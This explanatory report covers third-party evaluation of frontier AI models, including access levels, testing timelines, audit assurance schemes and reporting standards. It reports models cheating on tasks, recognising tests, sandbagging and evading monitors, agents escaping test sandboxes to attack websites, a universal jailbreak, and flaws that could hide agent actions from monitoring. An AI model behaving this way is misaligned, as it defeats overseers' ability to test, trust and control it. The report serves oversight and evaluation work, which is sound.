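# Transparency, training and reporting for third-party AI evaluators

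## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and what do they lack?

In third-party AI evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI system test it and check safety claims about it. The company, called the developer, also tests its own models and decides who else may test them before release. Outsiders have less to gain from a good result, and they can bring knowledge, such as virology, that the developer's staff may lack. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit, is probably the best-known evaluator. The practice is young. The earliest report listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, on GPT-4 and Claude, dates from March 2023. METR and its peers now test many of the most capable models before release, but there are few common rules on what they may see, what they may publish, whom they may warn or how evaluators are trained.

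### Tests, attacks and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Researchers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to the system and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" only for a single test or measurement, and "assessment" for the wider judgement about whether test scores, documents and interviews support a claim. What people call a pre-release evaluation is usually an assessment in OpenAI's sense.

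Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find weaknesses before others do. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, red-teamed GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that kept reapplying the pattern through a longer task.

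An auditor checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, often using evidence that the public cannot see. METR (2026) did something close to this when it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic made its own argument about the model's sabotage risk.

Sometimes this kind of review is the only practical option. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside assessors to criticise the method and results, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. The company changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting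 the other recommendations.

Testers also differ in their relationship to the developer. In-house testers are its employees. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, describes a process in which in-house teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders complementing this work where the developer thinks it appropriate. Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer, usually in exchange for early or deeper access. These agreements don't always involve payment; METR signs confidentiality agreements but accepts no money. Uncontracted evaluators test whatever any customer or downloader can reach. METR does this as well, and it labels its report on GPT-5 "Partnership" and its reports on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement".

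The newest kind of outside evaluator is the embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September 2026, with the consultancy Accenture. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Shorter trials preceded these partnerships. In one from March 2026, listed on METR's *Updates* page, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

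### From contract to publication

METR's June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case for following the steps in order, because METR wrote down the terms as well as the results.

Evaluators who work with OpenAI first sign a non-disclosure agreement. The excerpts OpenAI has published define confidential information broadly, including unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in cash or in credit for using its models, and states that no payment depends on the findings. Some assessors decline payment. Evaluators also have to protect confidential information within their own organizations. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality in a post on its security practices. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a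 codename when discussing it.

Next the developer provides access. For Sol, METR (2026) could send prompts to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. Versions with fewer safeguards matter because testers learn little about whether a model can do a dangerous task when it refuses. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, and received a setup guide and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

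METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. Researchers run the model on a suite of software tasks with known human completion times, score each attempt, fit a curve of success against task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours,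 with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This reassuring conclusion therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

Besides cheating, OpenAI lists several other things that can spoil a run: refusals, answers that leaked into the training data, tasks that nobody could solve as written, and sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it recognises a test. Results also depend on how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) the model can use. When AISI raised the token limit in a hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit, so a score from such a test is a lower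 bound on what the model can do.

The evaluator usually shares preliminary findings before finishing a draft. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public dates by miclchen, reports that METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

The developer then reviews the draft. OpenAI's contracts require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing, which the company describes as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the Sol case, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not vet its conclusions, and METR reports that it did not change any conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. METR also warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and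 that the exercise should not be treated as formal oversight.

Developers summarise outside evaluations in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and some evaluators also publish a full report. System cards can contain little detail about the methods behind the results. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the non-profit Transluce, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

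METR has come to doubt that the release of a single model is the right time to evaluate AI systems. After a first risk assessment across several developers in early 2026, METR (2026) argued in a progress report that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for detecting misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

### Who does the work

Non-profits carry out much of the best-known testing. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent the following year. Apollo Research looks for deception. In its tests of GPT-5.5, it set up a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but the result is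 less reassuring because Apollo found clear signs in the reasoning traces of 52% of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against none in the comparison runs. SecureBio covers biology, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records the highest scores of any model it had tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. Transluce studies AI systems more generally, and Stosz also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

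Commercial evaluators range from start-ups such as Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, to Accenture, whose AI business Faculty supplies the staff embedded at Anthropic. Bugcrowd and HackerOne come from software security, where they run programmes that reward people for reporting flaws.

The British government tests AI systems through AISI, and the US government does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators. Academics make up the rest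 of the field. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, for example, maintains a broad public evaluation of language models on which OpenAI has collaborated.

The outside evaluation sector is very small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reported in October 2026. For comparison, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say that figure is too low. If they are right, the gap between in-house and outside staffing is wider.

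Money has started to arrive. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, against total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. (Commitments are promises and may cover several years, so the two figures are not quite like for like.) Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. Hiring has not kept pace everywhere. Barnes has described METR as struggling to find enough researchers in spite of its funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

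### The workshop of October 2024

Many of the field's complaints were on record two years earlier. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a virtual workshop on third-party evaluation that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held with Humane Intelligence on 28 October 2024. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, opened by making the case for outside evaluators, arguing that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.

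Three panels followed. The speakers on current practice were Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face and Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's AI red team. The speakers on the design of evaluations were Deb Raji of Mozilla and Berkeley, Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University. The speakers on law were Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne and Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy.

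Many of the speakers wanted legal and technical protection for evaluators, in particular safe harbours, which are promises by developers not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. They also wanted standard procedures and a shared vocabulary. Cohen used "AI security" for protecting AI systems from the world and "AI safety" for protecting the world from AI systems, while Ellis had noticed that security researchers and AI researchers each tend to use their own term. Geiger explained that the distinction matters legally because existing law makes some room for people who test software security but may not cover someone who probes a chatbot for bias or toxic output. Chowdhury also called for a talent pipeline and wanted lawyers and auditors involved alongside AI specialists.

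Software security kept coming up because it already has the reporting channels, legal protection and bounties that AI evaluators were asking for. Carlini had worked as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems, and that job had rules about whom to tell and when. For flaws in AI models, his procedure amounted to writing a paper and posting it online. A flaw in a model that other companies build on affects all of them, and he did not know which to notify.

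Chowdhury had a more fundamental objection to the comparison. AI systems are probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. It is hard to identify the harm or the mechanism behind it, which makes the problem hard to fix.

The security specialists thought the difference mattered less. Ellis thought that finding AI vulnerabilities was very similar to finding software ones, Spring wanted the existing system for handling vulnerabilities to cover them, and McIlvenny estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of those she had seen in AI systems. The two sides probably had different failures in mind. McIlvenny was counting faults across a whole system, including the ordinary software around the model, where established security practices work well. They help much less with problems in what the model itself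 has learned to do, and even by her estimate about half the vulnerabilities would remain.

Westerhoff said she wanted more transparency, training, tooling and reporting mechanisms for third-party evaluators. Her team had already released PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool. She also hoped researchers at different companies would share more of their red-teaming techniques, an idea that dates to at least a 2020 proposal for a community of AI red teams.

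### Four needs

For nearly two years, this remained a specialists' agenda. Then, in the summer of 2026, AI agents from leading developers escaped their test environments and broke into outside websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for independent testing before release, and six companies promised in a White House accord of 29 September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Within weeks, the industry was relying on a few dozen small organisations, but nobody had settled the terms on which they would work. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report what they find.

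Evaluators most immediately need information. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI having caught it. A later model that appeared to misbehave less might have improved, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR does not believe a conventional pre-release test can distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

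Outside evaluators also need to be able to publish what they learn, including findings a developer would prefer to leave out. Publishing now often requires the developer's consent.

Evaluators may need to warn others of a danger long before their report is ready. Under contract terms OpenAI has published, an evaluator who saw something alarming in an unreleased model could not tell anyone else without the company's written permission, unless a law or court order required it. A researcher with no contract is free of that restriction but faces Carlini's problem of whom to tell, and may have no protection from a lawsuit.

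Finally, people need somewhere to learn how to evaluate AI systems, and mistakes in this work have become more dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents in hacking tests that outside evaluators ran on its models. A misconfigured testing environment had let the models reach the public internet.

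## What access, time and information does an evaluator need?

A developer decides which parts of a model an outside evaluator can reach, what else the evaluator may read and how many days the work can take. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate choices, since a developer can allow much more of one than another. Its review of public evaluation reports suggests that outside evaluators often get little access, information or time. Many could only query the model and read its answers, knew little about how the developer had built it, and had days rather than weeks to do the work.

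### Black, grey and white boxes

With black-box access, evaluators can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but they can't see the computation in between. This is enough to find many dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks before release. It is much less effective for showing that a problem is absent, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and the result depends heavily on how skilfully they prompt the model. They will probably miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) if they don't know the trigger.

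"Black-box access" describes what the evaluator can see, not which version of the model they query. Charnock and colleagues count several extras as black-box access: reading the chain of thought, switching off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and querying a "helpful-only" version without the usual trained refusals. These extras can matter as much as seeing the model's internals.

In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the helpful-only version reliably found a way past a commercial tool that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The launch candidate refused the task, but after Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models. This is why SecureBio asks developers for two kinds of snapshot, one as close as possible to what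 the public will get and one without safety filters or safety training.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who can only sample needs thousands of runs to measure that rate, but one who sees the probabilities can read it almost directly. Grey-box evaluators may also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own data to check whether this brings out abilities that safety training had suppressed.

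White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and change everything, including the activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer), the gradients that show how those numbers affect the output, and the training objective itself. Researchers can then edit the model's internal state and see what happens, or look for patterns that accompany lying. On open models, these methods have revealed harmful behaviour that input-output testing missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. But in November OpenAI signed an agreement for researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, to analyse its models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

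### Documents, logs and training details

Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information a developer might share into four kinds, with a minimal, a middle and a comprehensive version of each. The table omits the middle version. "Dual-use" material is information with both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Kind of information | Minimal disclosure | Comprehensive disclosure | What an evaluator can do with it |
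|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included | Proportions by category, curation methods, controlled searches of the data | Infer what the model may have learned and aim tests there |
| Deployment set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent | Tell a missing ability from an instruction not to use it |
| The developer's own evaluations | Assertions about the results | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts | Check the reported results and catch poor tests |
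| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and known vulnerabilities | Filter thresholds, adversarial prompts, direct access to the filters | Aim attacks at the weak points |

A developer may disclose very little to an evaluator. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had no way to check this, but the attestation was better than nothing because a false statement could later harm the company.

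Some of the most important failures are outside the model. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have had little chance of finding this. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

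### Four days with Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. SecureBio had agreed to test the model before release in five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard that SecureBio helped write, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

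The four business days came to six calendar days. SecureBio was able to test GPT-5.5, a weaker model, from 2 to 9 April. Testing windows vary, and METR had a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. He expects the shortage of time to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the rush happens because the companies have "all the bargaining power".

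Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly rely on existing benchmarks and basic prompting, and can't build new tests or repeat the ones that broke. A longer window risks delaying the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time, so that the version evaluated differs slightly from the one released.

With fewer days of testing, an evaluator can only set a looser upper bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 independent runs a day and never sees a failure. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. The bound is therefore 0.75% after four days (400 runs) and 0.15% after twenty days (2,000 runs).

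A model that fails once in 200 runs has about a 13% chance of completing the four-day test without a failure, and almost no chance of completing the 20-day one without a failure. Even under the tighter bound, a popular product could still fail many times, since a 0.15% failure rate would mean 1,500 failures in a million uses.

The calculation also relies on two assumptions that favour the evaluator, that the test runs resemble real use and that the evaluator recognises every failure. 2,000 runs of the same few prompts only measure how the model responds to those prompts. The calculation is also of little use for estimating the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for an input that works and doesn't care about the average.

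A model that recognises a test is even harder to allow for. If it recognises half of the runs and behaves well in all of those, only the other half count as evidence about its normal behaviour, and the four-day bound doubles to 1.5%. If it recognises every run, adding more won't help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its own alignment tests. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness.

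Testing is still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. But when a model recognises tests, evaluators also need other evidence, such as records of how it behaves in the developer's everyday work.

### Two ladders

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three Access Levels, partly to help specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define.

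AL1 means black-box access (including the helpful-only version and the chain of thought), mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. The authors suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own evaluation methods, and suits a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 means white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 days, and is for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The authors think AL2 is already "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. SecureBio had four days with Astra, well short of the 20 business days AL1 requires.

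In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start instead with how sure an audit's reader can be of its conclusion, given that the company may be careless or even dishonest. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the higher levels, the auditor examines the whole company, not just one system. Their cost estimates are loose, as they acknowledge.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
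|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take sophisticated prompting, any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
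| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques |

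The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow during 2027 if large investments began soon.

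Some arrangements from late 2026 closely resemble AAL-2. OpenAI's November agreements also cover Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes this but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. The difference matters because Apollo will see "selected" models and data and has to trust that they are representative, which is the weakness Brundage and colleagues list for AAL-2.

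The two schemes use their labels slightly differently. The black-box access in AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores behind a model's choice of each token, while Charnock and colleagues classify access to logits as grey-box. A report is therefore more useful if it lists what the evaluator could do, because the level of access alone doesn't make this clear.

### An experiment on access, data and compute

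Both schemes are based mostly on expert judgement about how useful deeper access is. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this.

In place of an auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to answer an audit question about another model, the target. They varied the probe's access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the target's final output. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind that output, then the target's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and compute by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

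The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group of people and its average for another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 tiny classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs, and nudged their training so that some had large gaps and some had small ones. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because a fairness gap is a fact about outputs. (The value of compute here probably owes something to the method. An auditor could also just subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing at all.)

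The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a different input, picked so that the prediction flips while the model's confidence stays about the same. The tests used 1,500 small classifiers, with 1 to 1,400 queries per model and probes of 500 to 100,000 parameters.

Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More data stopped helping much after about 100 queries, and larger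 probes rarely helped. Adding these average gains to the 0.50 baseline gives about 0.69 with full access, so access was necessary here but far from sufficient.

The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral-Small-3.1, Gemma-3, Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5). The probe had to decide whether a reply was a lie. The transcripts came from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench, in which a system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about a true-or-false statement. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the system prompt. It had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters and was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

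Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results differed a lot between models. From the reply text alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where it also kept improving with deeper layers.

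Goyal and colleagues found that the same probes did much worse on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. At every level of access that included hidden layers, more training data slightly lowered the average score. The probes may have partly learned to detect traces of an instruction to lie. An auditor worried about a model that lies unprompted won't have a neat set of labelled examples to train on, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant score.

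There are other reasons not to treat these figures as a guide to what a real audit would need. Two of the three tasks use toy classifiers, and the third covers one audit question on benchmark data. In the toy tasks, the probe learned from more than a thousand other models for which the researchers already had the answers, which no real auditor has. The charts show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are. On the other hand, a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiment also doesn't test access beyond activations, such as fine-tuning, training data, internal documents or interviews, which make up much of what evaluators are now asking for.

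### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible when an auditor can trade some of one for more of the other and do equally well. In the fairness task, data could mostly replace access, because the auditor could work out the answer from enough outputs. In the cheating task it couldn't, because the predictions alone showed no trace of the swap. In lie detection, data could partly replace access. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 for 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. The best result, 0.98, required both many transcripts and hidden layers. On Mistral, however, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

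The 3/n bound likewise depends on the number of runs, not the number of days, so an evaluator allowed 500 runs a day would lower it from 0.75% to 0.15% without an extension. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who can't allow more time provide log-probabilities, which give steadier estimates from fewer samples, and better documents, which help evaluators make sense of their results sooner. But a higher rate limit doesn't give a biologist time to think of a new test, and documents are less useful in a short window because evaluators have little time to read them.

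Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes for one another. A backdoor is very hard to find without internal access, even with the complete training data. The apparent disagreement with Goyal and colleagues is mostly due to the question the auditor is asking. More data helps only when the outputs contain at least a weak signal. Developers therefore have a fair argument for refusing internal access in a bias audit, but hardly any when the auditor is checking that their answers are genuine.

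Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. That seems right, though their own results show how easily such a rule could go wrong. A requirement calibrated on Gemma would have been too low for Mistral.

### Why developers hold back

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments describes practice among its member companies, which are AI developers. According to the report, the access assessors need depends on the purpose of the assessment. Assessors who confirm a developer's own work may re-run its tests, review its methods or check the reasoning that leads from the results to a safety claim. They need documents and results, and to re-run tests they also need a near-identical version of the model. Assessors who test robustness use their own methods or attack the safeguards, which usually requires more hands-on use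 of the model. Other assessors contribute expertise that the developer's own team lacks.

In each case, the Forum wants assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary", and to show first that they can protect it. For open-ended testing, it thinks a representative model and existing documentation may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". SecureBio asks for such a version every time. Judging by the Sol tests, SecureBio's position is the stronger one, at least for dangerous capabilities.

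Trade secrets are the most obvious worry. The Forum says training data and model weights need protection, and warns that evaluators may be unable to replicate a developer's tests exactly if doing so would reveal proprietary techniques. Even modest access can expose proprietary information, since an evaluator can infer details of a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities. Evaluators also tend to work for several rival companies and may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

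The security worry is about harm to the public. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help anyone trying to get round those safeguards. Providing access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, often in the busy weeks before a release.

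Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Developers can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API, so the weights never leave their servers. They can issue temporary accounts, log what each evaluator opens, and keep the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" study a rival's confidential information and stay out of any decision in which it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues also want the evaluator's confidential information protected, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its model to pass them.

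Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip, could in principle protect both the developer and the evaluator. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but so far only on small systems that aren't in production.

Simpler measures already work on a small scale. During the summer pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the building, and they still found serious flaws. But escorts and reading rooms take up staff time, which developers also say they lack. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison to coordinate each evaluation, and shared standards to shorten negotiations over terms. This should be manageable for two visitors over three weeks, but Apollo alone will send six people for four months.

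## What should an evaluator publish, and who controls the text?

Readers can learn very little from a test score on its own. Suppose one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) in a series from the international network of government institutes, uses this example to argue for confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the first score runs from 74% to 89%. By the same method, the second runs from 79% to 92%, so the higher score may be luck.

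If two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ each answer n randomly chosen questions, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their rates is 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]. The margin is about ten points with 100 questions and four points with around 600. An evaluator who gave both models the same questions could narrow the margin by comparing their answers question by question, but a reader who has only the two percentages can't.

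### What a reader needs to know

Sampling error is relatively easy to report, but readers also need to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and settings it had, what kinds of task it faced, how many attempts it got, who graded the answers, how long the evaluator had access, and who paid. Evaluators often use a second language model as the judge, and a judge that misclassifies refusals will bias every score in the same direction. ISED therefore wants reports to give the judge's version and prompt, and to explain how far humans checked its work.

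OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for third-party evaluations, the "shared playbook", starts with the claim a test is meant to support and distinguishes three kinds of claim. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest set-up a capable user would build. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. To find out whether safeguards work, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack a realistic adversary could manage.

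The same score can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness used compaction, which keeps the important parts of a long run in the model's context. An evaluator who leaves compaction out can still compare two models fairly, but will underestimate what GPT-5.5 can do.

OpenAI also suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of a success when they can measure success over repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. If a model succeeds 2% of the time at $5 an attempt, an attacker who can recognise a success would pay about $250 for one, even though the low success rate makes the model look weak.

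Evaluators should also show how they checked for cheating and other distortions, and how those checks changed the result. The change was large for GPT-5.4, as it was for Sol. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating.

This is good technical advice, and most of it applies to any developer's models. But the guidance has no rules on funding, conflicts of interest or who controls publication, and OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. The table compares the guidance with ISED's post and with the practices SecureBio follows under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

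| What the report should give | SecureBio, under AEF-1 | OpenAI, May 2026 | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Model configurations, tools, harness and other settings | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards | Version, temperature, system and user prompts |
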